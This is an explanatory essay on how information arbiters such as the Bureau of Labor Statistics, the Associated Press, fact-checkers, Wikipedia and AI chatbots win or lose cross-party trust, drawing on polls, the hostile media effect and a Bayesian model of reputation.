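# How information arbiters win and lose a reputation for even-handedness

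## What information arbiters do and what even-handedness means

In May 1948 General Motors and the United Automobile Workers (UAW) signed a contract that linked pay to a government statistic. Workers got an immediate raise of 11 cents an hour, with another 3 cents to follow after a year. Their wages would also rise or fall every quarter with the consumer price index, which most people then called the cost-of-living index. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiled it from the prices that urban working families paid. Time magazine later recalled that both sides had hailed the contract as a "noble experiment". Preis (1948), a Trotskyist writer who approved of the clause, gave the formula as one cent an hour for every 1.14 points on the index. Over the first quarter that counted, the index rose from 169.3 to 173.7, which he calculated as about a cent for each month.

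The company and the union had opposite interests in that number, because each extra point raised what the company paid the union's members. *History as Prologue*, a chapter of the Bureau's history *The First Hundred Years*, recounts that unions had also attacked the same index during the war, when they resented the government's limits on wages. Another chapter, *Ewan Clague*, describes how Clague, who took over the Bureau in 1946, then set up an advisory committee of union technicians and later one from business. He later suggested that work on these committees gave General Motors and the union enough confidence to use the index. Clague was crediting his own policy, and the two sides may simply have needed some number, but both still staked a great deal of money on figures they did not produce.

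The Bureau was serving them as an information arbiter, a body that people on opposing sides consult to settle what is true or what a fair account says. Unlike a court, an information arbiter usually cannot force its finding on the loser, and either side may stop consulting it. Two sides that share a source can also still quarrel. When the Bureau replaced its index with a revised one in 1953, the carmakers wanted the old series to continue for a while, but the UAW, which hoped to reopen its contracts, did not. President Eisenhower had to settle the dispute, and he extended the old series by six months.

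### Who the arbiters are

A wire service gathers news and supplies it to other outlets. In 1846, five New York newspapers founded what became the Associated Press (AP) to share the cost of bringing reports from the Mexican-American War, and it supplied both Democratic and Republican papers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Associated Press Got Its Start 175 Years Ago*. The AP is a cooperative owned by its member news organisations, which fund it along with other customers. Its editors decide what it reports.

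They also decide when to declare an election winner. The AP's Sweedler explains in *How and why the AP declares winners on election night* that a call means no other candidate can overtake the winner once officials have counted all the votes, and is not a prediction. According to OPB's *The AP has called winners in elections for more than 170 years* (2024), lobbying by campaigns or parties never affects a call, and the AP may hold off when the margin is under half a percentage point. Describing a result even-handedly is harder than calling it. When Democrats won the US Senate in November 2026, the AP's Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert (2026), in *Democrats have won the US Senate, ending Republican dominance in Washington*, called the result a "decisive rebuke", a phrase that a Republican reader could object to while accepting the tally.

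Politicians can punish wire services and other news outlets by denying their reporters access. In 2025, the White House barred the Associated Press (AP) from presidential events after the agency kept using the name Gulf of Mexico. That April, a federal judge ordered the White House to restore full access, as the AP reported in *AP wins reinstatement to White House events* (2025), and the government appealed. In October 2026, a judge blocked the administration from banning reporters from CNN, MS NOW and Politico, according to the AP's *Judge blocks Trump administration from banning CNN, MS NOW and Politico* (2026).

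Statistical agencies publish the official counts of jobs, prices, deficits and people. Taxpayers fund them, so a legislature can weaken them by cutting their budgets. After Republicans won the congressional elections of 1946, the BLS lost about 700 of its 1,700 employees to budget cuts. The General Motors contract then spared it a further cut, because even hostile members of Congress could see that labor peace in the car industry now depended on the index. Career staff compute the figures, but the president chooses the commissioner, with the Senate's approval, and can dismiss that person. Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer in August 2025 after weak employment numbers, accusing her without evidence of manipulating them. A year later the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the Bureau in 2015 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto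 wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

Professional fact-checkers, such as PolitiFact and Snopes in the United States, publish verdicts on claims that others have made in public. Their editors choose which claims to check. Their money comes from some mix of grants, donations, advertising and fees from technology companies. A funder who dislikes the verdicts, or the political trouble they bring, can stop paying. Meta, the owner of Facebook, for example, announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

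Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief. Volunteers write the encyclopedia, argue over its wording on public discussion pages, and can undo one another's changes or block people who break the rules. The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit funded mostly by small donations from readers, runs the site but leaves the articles to the volunteers. Governments have little control over such a scattered group, but they can cut off readers' access to the site, as Turkey did from 2017 to 2020.

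AI chatbots are the newest kind of information arbiter. People increasingly ask them questions they might once have looked up in an older source. No editor reads an answer before the user does, and two people who ask about the same dispute may get different answers, so outsiders have no single published article to inspect. Subscribers, business customers and investors fund them. The developer shapes a chatbot's answers through training, and its operator can shape them further through a system prompt, the standing instructions an AI system receives before a user's first message. An owner can rewrite those instructions in an afternoon. Customers can leave and governments can regulate, but no group like Wikipedia's volunteers can overrule the developer.

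### Accuracy, independence and even-handedness

People who call a source "unbiased" may mean that it is accurate, independent, or even-handed. A source is accurate if its statements fit the facts, independent if nobody with a stake in the answer can dictate it, and even-handed if it holds all sides to the same standard.

A newspaper that checks only one party's speeches can be accurate without being even-handed. Even if it got every verdict right, a regular reader would end up believing that only that party lies. The newspaper may also be independent, if its owner dislikes the party but takes orders from nobody.

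The 1948 price index had the opposite problem. The Bureau applied the same method no matter who stood to gain, but the index understated rents because it left out newly built housing. The Bureau acknowledged the fault, and Congress paid for a revision in 1949. An understated index meant smaller raises, so an honest error cost workers money. In 1951 the United Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers, a union that the main industrial federation had expelled as Communist-dominated, called the index inherently "pro-employer" and issued a rival one. A House subcommittee heard from the Bureau, business and the unions, listed several technical problems with the index, and rejected the Electrical Workers' criticisms. Inaccuracy that hurts one side looks like partiality to the people it hurts, and telling the two apart requires an inquiry into the method.

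A statistician whom a minister can sack is not fully independent, even if every figure is accurate. The public cares about independence too, with good reason, because hardly anyone can recount the votes or check the prices behind an inflation figure. People therefore judge a number by asking who could have pressured the person who produced it.

### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

Even-handedness has two rival meanings. Equal treatment means applying the same rules to every side, whatever the results. Equal outcomes means giving each side the same share of favourable and unfavourable results.

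When one team plays rougher, a referee cannot call both the same share of each team's fouls and the same number against each team. If the rough team commits 20 fouls in a match and its opponents commit 10, a referee who calls 80 per cent of each team's fouls will call 16 against the rough team and 8 against its opponents. To call 12 against each, the referee would have to ignore eight of the rough team's fouls, call all ten of the opponents' fouls, and invent two more. In general, if the teams commit *a* and *b* fouls and the referee calls a share *d* of them, the counts will be *d* × *a* and *d* × *b*. For any *d* above zero, these are equal only if *a* equals *b*.

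Now suppose that both teams commit 16 fouls, and a referee with a grudge calls all of one team's fouls but only half of the other's. The count is again 16 to 8, so a spectator who sees only the count cannot tell this referee from the fair one.

Critics of fact-checkers are often in that spectator's position. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) examined 15 years of fact-checks by Snopes and PolitiFact and found political asymmetries. The study could not establish whether the organisations' preferences caused the imbalance or one side produced more falsehoods, because nobody knows the full set of false claims the fact-checkers chose from.

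Researchers can judge even-handedness better when they can observe conduct as well as penalties. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Accounts that had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as those that had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020, according to Tech Policy Press' *New studies shed light on misinformation, news consumption and content moderation*. The #Trump2020 group had also shared news from less reliable sites, so a neutral rule against misinformation would have penalized it more. The gap in suspensions therefore doesn't prove bias, but it doesn't rule it out either, since a platform could be biased against a group that also breaks the rules more often.

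Reason, a libertarian magazine, raised an objection that many conservatives would make about the word "misinformation" itself. If one political side decides what counts as misinformation, applying the rule equally does little to show that the arbiter is fair. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) partly answers this objection by using verdicts from Community Notes, a programme on X in which a correction appears only if users with differing views agree that it helps. Under that rule, too, Republicans' posts drew 2.3 times as many flags as Democrats' posts, and the researchers found no surplus of Republicans on X that could explain the difference. Volunteers still choose which posts to write notes about, which leaves some room for slant, but less than when a company or a small staff of editors both picks the claims and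 judges them.

Of the two standards, equal treatment is the one an arbiter can meet honestly, because it controls its own rules but not how the parties behave. The rules themselves can still favour one side. A league that banned only the tackle one team favours would be applying the same rule to everybody. A fair test of a rule is whether both sides would have accepted it before they knew whom it would hurt. General Motors and the union passed that test in 1948, when they signed a formula that could raise or lower wages.

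### Deserving trust and having it

An arbiter can meet that standard and get no credit for it, because the public mostly sees how often it rules against each side. In 1952 Aryness Joy Wickens, the Bureau's deputy commissioner, warned her fellow statisticians that being competent, fair and honest was not enough. They also had "to be able to prove to a statistically unsophisticated public" that their figures deserved trust.

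An arbiter's reputation for even-handedness can be better or worse than it deserves. In 1969 Reuters, the British news agency, agreed to open a new reporting service in the Middle East at the secret request of a propaganda unit in the Foreign Office. To hide the subsidy, the BBC was to pay Reuters inflated subscriptions, £350,000 over four years, and the Treasury would compensate the BBC. Only three senior people at the BBC were to know the purpose. The head of its external services warned that anything above £30,000 a year would "look fishy". The BBC's *How the UK secretly funded a Middle East news agency* bases this account on government files, which also record that Reuters "would not accept government control" and that officials hoped only for some political influence. The files therefore do not show that Reuters slanted its reports, but its customers wrongly believed that no government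 was paying for the service. Reuters has since conceded that the arrangement broke its own principles.

Andreas Georgiou had the reverse experience. He ran ELSTAT, the Greek statistical agency, and in 2013 prosecutors charged him with inflating the 2009 budget deficit and thereby worsening the terms of the country's bailout. Protothema's *EU to issue supportive statement for ex-ELSTAT head Georgiou* (2016) noted that Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, had verified ELSTAT's data. He still left office under suspicion in 2015. *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025), an opinion piece firmly on his side, reports that an appeals council acquitted him of the main charge for the third time in 2019. In a parallel case, a court sentenced him to two years in prison for releasing corrected figures without first putting them to a vote. The International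 Statistical Institute (ISI, 2025) argued that European rules on professional independence supported his actions, and welcomed the Greek Supreme Court's decision to reopen the case. Eurostat's check is the best evidence that the numbers were sound, but Greeks who blamed the EU for austerity would probably not have trusted it.

Most arbiters start out under suspicion. In 2026, Trusting News, which trains journalists, reported a survey in which 72 per cent of Americans thought that the government and politicians influence the news. Even if that belief is unfair to a given newsroom, the newsroom may not be able to function as an arbiter while people hold it.

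The second depends on cross-party trust, which means that substantial shares of opposing parties' supporters trust a source at the same time. An overall average can't show this. If two parties are equally large, a source trusted by half of each and a source trusted by 90 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other both average 50 per cent, but only the first could settle an argument between them. Cross-party trust is a fact about the audience, so it may not match what a source deserves. Reuters could have had it in 1969 without fully deserving it, while Georgiou could lack it despite deserving it.

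Most of the surveys that compare trust across party lines come from the United States, which has two large parties and unusually bitter quarrels about its media. It is uncertain how far their results apply to countries with many parties or a strong public broadcaster. On some points, evidence from other countries is more useful. The Greek case, for example, shows what courts can do to a statistician whose figures have already passed an outside check.

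## Measuring whether opposing sides trust an arbiter

To measure cross-party trust, a pollster needs the share of each party's supporters who trust the source and the difference between those shares, called the partisan gap. It also helps to know how these figures shifted when power last changed hands, since people may trust an agency only while their own party runs it.

The gap alone can mislead badly, as it did recently for US federal agencies. The figures come from *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago. In July and August 2026 the centre asked 1,036 adults how much they trusted 15 kinds of source for information about the government. The table gives the share of people in each party who trusted federal agencies at least a moderate amount, in this poll and two earlier ones.

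| Poll | President | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (Democrats minus Republicans) | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Trump | 56% | 48% | +8 | 52% |
| July–August 2024 | Biden | 72% | 26% | +46 | 49% |
| July–August 2026 | Trump | 41% | 49% | −8 | 45% |

Between 2024 and 2026, the gap in trust went from 46 points, with Democrats higher, to 8 points, with Republicans higher. Democrats' trust fell by 31 points and Republicans' rose by 23, so the average of the two parties fell even as the gap shrank. A gap can close because one side loses trust or because the other gains it, and there would be no gap if nobody trusted the agencies. These figures are the shares with "at least a moderate amount" of trust, according to the charts and press release from AP-NORC (2026). One summary slide mislabels them as the shares with "a great deal or quite a bit."

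The Republicans' eight-point lead and the four-point fall in the average could both be noise, but the swings within each party are much too large for that. A February poll of similar size by AP-NORC (2026) had a margin of error of about six points for each party. If the summer poll was about as precise, the margin on the difference between the parties was roughly eight and a half points.

An arbiter needs the trust of both sides, so it matters that the share trusting the agencies' information in the less trusting party rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 41 per cent in 2026. But that party was the Republicans in 2024 and the Democrats in 2026, so much of the increase came from a change of president. It is fairer to compare 2026 with 2020, when Trump was also in office. Republicans' trust was almost the same in both years, while Democrats' trust was 15 points lower in 2026, having fallen from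 a majority to a minority.

Only 9 per cent of Republicans had strong trust in agencies in 2026, meaning they trusted them "a great deal" or "quite a bit", compared with 8 per cent two years earlier. Nearly all of the Republican rise was therefore in moderate trust. Among Democrats, strong trust fell from 30 to 12 per cent. Among all adults it fell from 18 to 11 per cent, the largest drop for any of the 15 sources, according to USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026). USAFacts, a non-profit that publishes government data, paid for the poll.

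Another polling firm, SSRS (2026), asked specifically about federal statistics and got a similar result. The share of adults who tend to trust them fell from 53 per cent in 2025 to 47 per cent in 2026. Republicans (53 per cent) and Democrats (50 per cent) did not differ significantly.

### When power changes hands

Supporters of the president's party usually think better of the government, as is natural when the question is about how well it governs. The Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points* reports Gallup's figures. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 20 per cent of Republicans trusted the government to handle international problems. A year later, under Trump, 84 per cent did. Over the same period, Democrats' trust in its handling of domestic problems fell from 69 per cent to 13 per cent.

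Trust in information from federal agencies was steadier, as one would expect when most of the staff and methods stay after a president leaves. It swung by 23 and 31 points, compared with 64 and 56. Even the smaller swings are large for agencies that both parties are supposed to rely on.

Some of the decline in trust among Democrats may be a sensible response to evidence about the agencies' independence. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) suggested that Trump's attempts to dismantle parts of the federal bureaucracy may have damaged confidence, particularly among Democrats. Trump had also dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025.

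The rise in Republicans' trust is harder to explain in the same way, because they also saw more political influence on the information. In the AP-NORC polls, the share of Republicans who said that the president's political beliefs had a great deal or quite a bit of influence on government information rose from 45 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026. Perhaps they minded the influence less when the president was from their own party.

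Trust in journalists follows a different pattern. *Majority of Americans express low confidence in journalists* (Eddy, 2026) reports eight surveys by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, between April 2020 and December 2025. In every survey, the share of people with at least a fair amount of confidence that journalists act in the public's interest was 35 to 54 percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Democrats remained more confident as the presidency passed from Trump to Biden and back to Trump. In the latest survey, the shares were 61 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans.

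A gap in trust that reverses with each president suggests that people are judging whoever controls the arbiter, so the obvious remedy is to protect its independence. If the gap persists from one president to the next, that suggests one side objects to the arbiter's own staff or work, which a change of government will not fix. Real cases can involve both. The share of Republicans with at least some trust in information from national news organisations rose from 40 to 53 per cent in the six months to March 2025, but Pew's researcher found it hard to tell how much of this was due to the new administration, according to Bauder, who covers the media for the AP.

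### The few outlets that both parties trust

YouGov (2026), a polling firm, asked 2,102 adult citizens in May 2026 about 48 news outlets. It scored each outlet by net trust, the share who called it trustworthy minus the share who called it untrustworthy. The Weather Channel came first at +50, followed by the public broadcaster PBS at +26 and the Wall Street Journal at +22.

Those overall scores are a poor measure of agreement between the parties. PBS ranked second in the country even though its net trust was 78 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Only 10 of the 48 outlets had positive net trust among both parties. They included The Weather Channel and five outlets known for business or economic news: Forbes, the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times, Business Insider and the Economist.

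Democrats trusted 42 of the 48 outlets on balance and Republicans trusted 15. The two parties had ten trusted outlets in common, one more than the minimum possible, since at most six of the Republicans' 15 could be outlets that Democrats didn't trust. The share of outlets with positive net trust in both parties varies from year to year. YouGov (2025) put it at 27 per cent, up from 13 per cent in 2024, and in 2026 it was 21 per cent, though the list of outlets also changed slightly between surveys.

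Pew found even less common ground in a larger survey with a different method. *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025) asked 9,482 adults which of 30 sources they had heard of, which of those they generally trusted, and which of the rest they distrusted. According to the AP's *Study finds little agreement between Republicans and Democrats on media sources*, Republicans were more likely to trust than distrust eight of the 30 sources, and Democrats 23. Only Forbes and the Wall Street Journal were on both lists.

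Net trust is the share of people who trust a source minus the share who distrust it, so a gap in net trust cannot be compared directly with a gap in the share who trust. When five people in a hundred switch from trust to distrust, the share who trust falls by five points but net trust falls by ten. In Pew's survey, 58 per cent of Democrats trusted CNN and 14 per cent distrusted it, while 21 per cent of Republicans trusted it and 58 per cent distrusted it. The partisan gap is therefore 37 points in the share who trust CNN, but 81 points in net trust (+44 against −37). YouGov's 85-point gaps for CNN and Fox News are gaps in net trust, so they do not mean that those channels divide the parties nearly twice as much as federal agencies did in 2024.

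### What surveys miss

People use sources they do not trust. The share of adults who got information from federal agencies at least daily rose from 8 per cent in 2024 to 12 per cent in 2026, according to AP-NORC (2026), while trust in the agencies was falling. Social media was the most common daily source of information about the government, at 42 per cent, but only 12 per cent of adults put strong trust in it. Someone who needs the unemployment rate may have no other source. An arbiter can keep working without being trusted, as the price index did when unions that had resented it wrote it into their contracts, but it will be vulnerable once a rival source appears.

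Low name recognition also distorts the results. In Pew's survey, 21 per cent of Republicans trusted CNN and only 14 per cent trusted the Tucker Carlson Network, a conservative outlet. But 94 per cent of Republicans had heard of CNN, and only 37 per cent had heard of the Tucker Carlson Network. Among Republicans who had heard of each outlet, 38 per cent trusted the Tucker Carlson Network and 16 per cent distrusted it, compared with 22 and 62 per cent for CNN. Renaming an outlet can also affect the results. When the cable channel MSNBC became MS NOW, the share of people who told YouGov they did not know how trustworthy it was doubled from 17 to 34 per cent. Its net trust fell by 12 points, perhaps partly because of the unfamiliar name.

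This is a particular problem for a news wholesaler. About a third of Americans told Pew they had not heard of the Associated Press, though many of them must have read its reports in other outlets. Their trust in those outlets may rest partly on the AP's work, but survey questions that name the AP will not measure that effect.

Respondents also take cues from their party. Hardly anyone has read or watched all 48 outlets on YouGov's list, so many people must be judging by reputation, which political leaders help to shape. The wording of a question can prompt or avoid such cues. In 2026, 36 per cent of adults told SSRS that they had very little or no trust in "federal statistics, such as the unemployment rate", while 54 per cent said the same of "the Federal government", which produces those statistics. A poll can't easily separate a considered opinion of an arbiter from a show of party loyalty.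 How people use the information is often better evidence, especially when they have money at stake.

### Why the same report can offend both sides

Even a perfectly even-handed arbiter might not close the gap, because opposing sides can each see the same report as biased against them. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) reported the best-known demonstration, an experiment with 144 Stanford students. Sixty-eight described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab, and 49 as neutral or mixed.

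The students watched 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps in Beirut in September 1982. Lebanese Christian militiamen had carried out the killings after Israeli troops moved into West Beirut, and the coverage dealt largely with Israel's responsibility. The students all saw the same six segments, usually in groups that mixed students with different views. They then rated the programmes from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair and impartial.

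Pro-Israeli students gave an average rating of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7. Both groups thought the news favoured their opponents. Pro-Israeli students recalled that 16 per cent of the references to Israel were favourable and 57 per cent unfavourable, while pro-Arab students recalled 42 and 26 per cent. Each group expected the broadcasts to turn neutral viewers against its own side.

Vallone and his colleagues proposed two causes. Someone who believes the facts overwhelmingly favour one side will consider a balanced report unfair, even while agreeing that it is balanced. Partisans may also notice or remember the hostile parts of a report more than the friendly ones. When the researchers adjusted for differences in what students recalled, the two groups still disagreed strongly about fairness, which suggests both causes were at work.

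In both partisan groups, the students who rated themselves as better informed saw more bias against their side, perhaps because they knew more facts that the programmes left out. They also tended to care more about the conflict, so the experiment could not fully separate the effect of knowledge from that of involvement.

The experiment could not establish that the coverage was fair, because the researchers had no independent measure of its slant. Neutral students gave it an average of 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli students' rating, although the better-informed neutrals rated it about midway between the two camps. But the coverage cannot have favoured both sides, so at least one group was mistaken about the direction of any bias.

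The effect also depends on people having strong feelings about the issue. Before the Beirut study, but after the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate articles about the election. They found no general tendency to see hostile bias, and few of the participants still had strong feelings about the election. In a telephone survey three days before the election, 66 per cent of 160 registered voters said the media had generally been fair. But of those who did see bias, 89 per cent thought it ran against their own candidate. So most of an arbiter's audience may think it is fair, while the people who complain come from both sides.

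Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that an arbiter is fair, because committed partisans would probably complain about a fair report and might also complain about one that leaned somewhat towards them.

Later researchers kept the text the same and changed only who readers thought had written it. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Gunther and Liebhart (2006) with an article on genetically modified food. Partisans saw hostile bias when they believed a journalist had written it but not when they believed a student had. The 2025 paper reports two experiments from late 2022, in which a total of 1,197 Americans read the same balanced article about gun regulation. Those who believed an AI system had written it saw less hostility than those who believed a journalist had, but only if their prior view of AI was negative or middling.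 Few Americans had used a chatbot when the experiments took place. In a 2026 AP-NORC poll on 15 sources, chatbots had the lowest share of people who trusted them strongly, at 7 per cent.

One study suggests that the name matters less. Kaufhold (2024) showed 1,332 people material from Fox News and MSNBC and found that partisans objected to content from the other side but did not regard the outlets themselves as hostile. An arbiter may therefore fail to calm its critics if it changes the name on its work but not the work itself.

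### How reasonable readers come to disagree about an arbiter

People can reach opposite opinions of an arbiter without misremembering anything. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro explain how in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). Readers who cannot check a report directly judge its source partly by whether the report seems plausible, so the source looks competent to them when it reports what they already believe and careless when it surprises them.

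Suppose an arbiter is either accurate, and right 90 per cent of the time, or worthless, and right 50 per cent of the time. Readers cannot tell which kind it is, and at first think both equally likely. The arbiter then rules that a claim is false.

Let *p* be the probability that a reader gave the claim of being true before the ruling. An accurate arbiter would call the claim false by mistake in 10 per cent of the cases where it is true, and correctly in 90 per cent of the cases where it is false. The chance of a "false" ruling from an accurate arbiter is therefore

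*L* = 0.1 × *p* + 0.9 × (1 − *p*).

A worthless arbiter rules "false" half the time whatever the facts are. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the reader should now put the probability that the arbiter is accurate at *L* / (*L* + 0.5).

For a reader who was 90 per cent sure the claim was true, *L* is 0.18 and the answer is 0.18 / 0.68, or 26 per cent. For one who was only 10 per cent sure, *L* is 0.82 and the answer is 0.82 / 1.32, or 62 per cent. The two readers began with the same opinion of the arbiter and both reasoned correctly from what they believed, but a single ruling has left them 36 points apart.

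The ruling still moves both readers toward the arbiter's finding. The first reader's confidence in the claim falls from 90 to 79 per cent, and the second's from 10 to about 5. But the arbiter loses the trust of the first reader, who most needed the correction. If the audience is split evenly between such readers, average trust drops from 50 to 44 per cent, and by symmetry it would have dropped just as far if the ruling had gone the other way.

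Repeated rulings widen the gap in trust. Suppose the arbiter rules against three unrelated claims, and the two readers disagreed about each as much as they did about the first. The first reader now gives a 4 per cent chance that the arbiter is accurate, and the second gives 82 per cent. An honest arbiter that keeps ruling against one side's beliefs can lose the trust of nearly everyone on that side without making a mistake.

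In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, news outlets that want a reputation for quality slant their reports towards what their customers already believe, even though everyone may end up worse off. This strategy works for an outlet with customers on only one side, but not for an arbiter that serves both, because a ruling that reassures one side will look incompetent to the other.

Later events can repair the damage. If everyone learns that the claim was false, both readers know that the arbiter was right and no longer need to rely on their earlier guesses. An accurate arbiter is right 90 per cent of the time and a worthless one 50 per cent, so both readers now put the chance that the arbiter is accurate at 0.9 / 1.4, or 64 per cent. Had the claim turned out to be true, both would have put it at 17 per cent. Feedback brings the two sides to the same level of trust in either case, but that level is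 higher than where they started only if the arbiter was right.

That repair depends on readers accepting the same evidence. The students in the Beirut experiment saw identical broadcasts but gave different accounts of them. People who care as much about a dispute as those students did might also disagree about any evidence meant to settle it.

### Does quick feedback explain trust in weather and financial news?

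Gentzkow and Shapiro's model implies that outlets have less reason to slant their reports when the truth soon comes out, and the worked example implies that both sides should then judge them more alike. The Weather Channel seems to fit this well, because if it forecasts rain for Tuesday, everyone in town can check on Tuesday. People can check some claims about companies against share prices almost as quickly, which might explain why both parties trust financial publications so much.

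Other financial outlets do not fit this pattern. Fox Business Channel covers the same markets, and its viewers can look up the same closing prices, but its net trust in YouGov's 2026 survey was 65 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. MediaPost's *'Trust' In News* reports that in YouGov's 2025 survey the general broadcaster NBC had net trust of +16 among all adults, compared with +6 for the financial channel CNBC and +2 for Fox Business. The business titles that both parties trust also print much that closing prices cannot confirm, such as The Economist's policy arguments and Forbes's famous lists of rich people. Quick feedback does not guarantee cross-party trust, and some outlets appear to have that trust without much quick feedback.

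Inflation gives a further, imperfect test, because shoppers see prices every week. In a survey early in the year, YouGov (2026) found that 59 per cent of Democrats but only 28 per cent of Republicans thought the government underestimated the inflation rate. For unemployment, which most people cannot observe for themselves, the figures were 62 and 26 per cent, so the gap was almost as wide for the number that people could partly check. However, a shopper sees only one household's prices, and two shoppers can honestly disagree about the national average, so official inflation figures may not get the kind of feedback that the model requires.

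A simpler explanation for why both parties trust weather forecasts is that they do not disagree about the weather beforehand. In the worked example, a reader's opinion of the arbiter after a ruling depends only on *p*. If Democrats and Republicans think rain equally likely, they will draw the same conclusion about the forecaster whether or not anyone checks if it rained. Weather forecasts also get quick feedback, so The Weather Channel's success cannot show whether that or the lack of prior disagreement matters.

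Financial titles may also benefit from their image. YouGov describes them as focused on economic news "at least in name or reputation", and a name such as Business Insider suggests that the publication is not mainly about politics. Republicans may trust a business paper where they would not trust a general one, while Democrats may see it as part of the established press. That is a guess, but it would explain why Fox Business does so much worse with Democrats, who distrust the channel it is named after.

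A better test needs a question that the parties disagree about strongly beforehand and that events then settle in public. Election calls come close. Supporters of each candidate may expect to win, the AP declares a winner, and officials finish counting soon afterwards. But the count can confirm the AP's call only for people who believe the count, and in the summer of 2026 AP-NORC found that 32 per cent of adults had little or no trust in the government's certification of the coming midterm results.

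## Serving clients of every party and choosing neutral words: wire services

A wire service has a practical reason to want cross-party trust, because its customers include newspapers that back opposing parties and can cancel their subscriptions. Most readers never judge the agency directly, but the editors who pay for its copy do so every day.

### One report for papers of every party

Moses Yale Beach, publisher of the New York Sun, came up with the cost-sharing arrangement that produced the Associated Press in 1846. New America's *A Different Kind of AP History* (2015) recounts how he combined boats, an express rider and the telegraph to get war news from Mexico ahead of the mail, then offered his New York rivals an equal share in the venture. Where a telegraph office limited each sender to 15 minutes, nobody gained by queuing behind a competitor to send the same news.

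Prescott wrote in 1860, in *History, Theory and Practice of the Electric Telegraph*, that nearly all American dailies had joined the AP arrangement, which cost about $200,000 a year. The New York papers paid about half and papers elsewhere divided the rest, with country papers paying $30 or $40 a month. At ordinary rates, the telegraphic news in a single issue of a big-city paper would have cost at least $500, more than a country paper paid the AP in a year.

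If the AP's agents had started to favour one party, the slant would have brought in little new money, because that party's papers already subscribed, and papers on the other side might have left. Losing them would have saved very little, because dispatches still had to travel to New York and operators just dropped copies along the way. If the departing papers had taken with them half of the $100,000 that came from outside New York, the remaining members would have had to pay $200,000 between them instead of $150,000, a third more. The higher bills would then have given other papers a reason to leave.

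This is the reverse of the incentive to slant that Gentzkow and Shapiro's model gives a newspaper with readers on only one side.

Lawrence Gobright, the AP's agent in Washington, described the resulting style to the House Judiciary Committee in February 1862. "My business is merely to communicate facts", he testified, and his instructions did not let him comment on them. His dispatches went to "papers of all manner of politics", whose editors could add their own comments. He said special correspondents might write to suit their own papers.

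The AP's rules left room for those correspondents. According to Prescott, members could receive exclusive dispatches by telegraph only from Washington and Albany, the national and New York State capitals. A paper could therefore take the shared account of a debate in Congress and also print its own correspondent's version. Neutral copy was easier to sell because papers could get partisan coverage from their own correspondents.

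Gobright was also defending himself. The committee was investigating how the AP had got around the wartime censors, so he had good reason to present himself as a mere conduit. New America suggests that the complaint may have come from newspapers that resented officials' favourable treatment of the agency. An agency can be neutral between its customers and still be close to the government. The historian Menahem Blondheim, who wrote *News over the Wires*, also stressed how useful the AP and Lincoln's administration were to each other.

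The commercial pressure to be even-handed also protects only the groups that own newspapers. During the civil rights movement, the AP's reporting offended publishers in both the North and the South, and its archives hold many letters from angry editors demanding corrections or retractions. Its reporters still kept covering the violence in Birmingham, Selma and Little Rock. Black Southerners had much less influence among the AP's members than white publishers did, so an agency that cared only about its subscriptions might well have softened those reports.

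### Did the telegraph make news neutral?

A familiar explanation for neutral news writing is the cost of the telegraph, rather than the need to serve clients of every party. Sending words by telegraph was expensive, so correspondents supposedly cut the opinion and sent only facts, which then became the standard of good journalism.

The best evidence for a link between wire news and neutral reporting comes from *News Bias and the Telegraph* (Shaw, 1967), which studied how Wisconsin daily papers covered presidential campaigns between 1852 and 1916. Biased stories declined sharply in the 1880s, and Shaw attributed the decline to the papers' growing reliance on telegraph news. That is plausible, since a paper that prints a lot of wire copy also takes on its tone.

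But newspapers had been using the telegraph for more than thirty years by then. Some delay was natural, because *The Electric Telegraph, News Coverage, and Political Participation* notes that only daily papers could afford to gather news that way in the years up to 1852. Even so, party loyalty barely changed for a generation. The economists Matthew Gentzkow, Edward Glaeser and Claudia Goldin report in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* that about 85 per cent of newspapers had a party affiliation in 1850, and that the figure for urban dailies was similar in 1870. The share of political newspapers claiming independence rose only after that, from 11 per cent in 1870 to 62 per cent in 1920.

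The three economists attribute the change to the newspaper business. As cities grew and newsprint became cheaper, a publisher could earn more from a mass readership than from a party's patronage, and a strident party paper drove away half of its potential buyers. Newspapers in one city after another came to face the same incentive that the AP had faced from the start. Shaw's result fits this account nearly as well as it fits the telegraph explanation, because Wisconsin's publishers were probably seeking more readers in the same years that they bought more wire news. Evidence from one state cannot easily separate the two causes.

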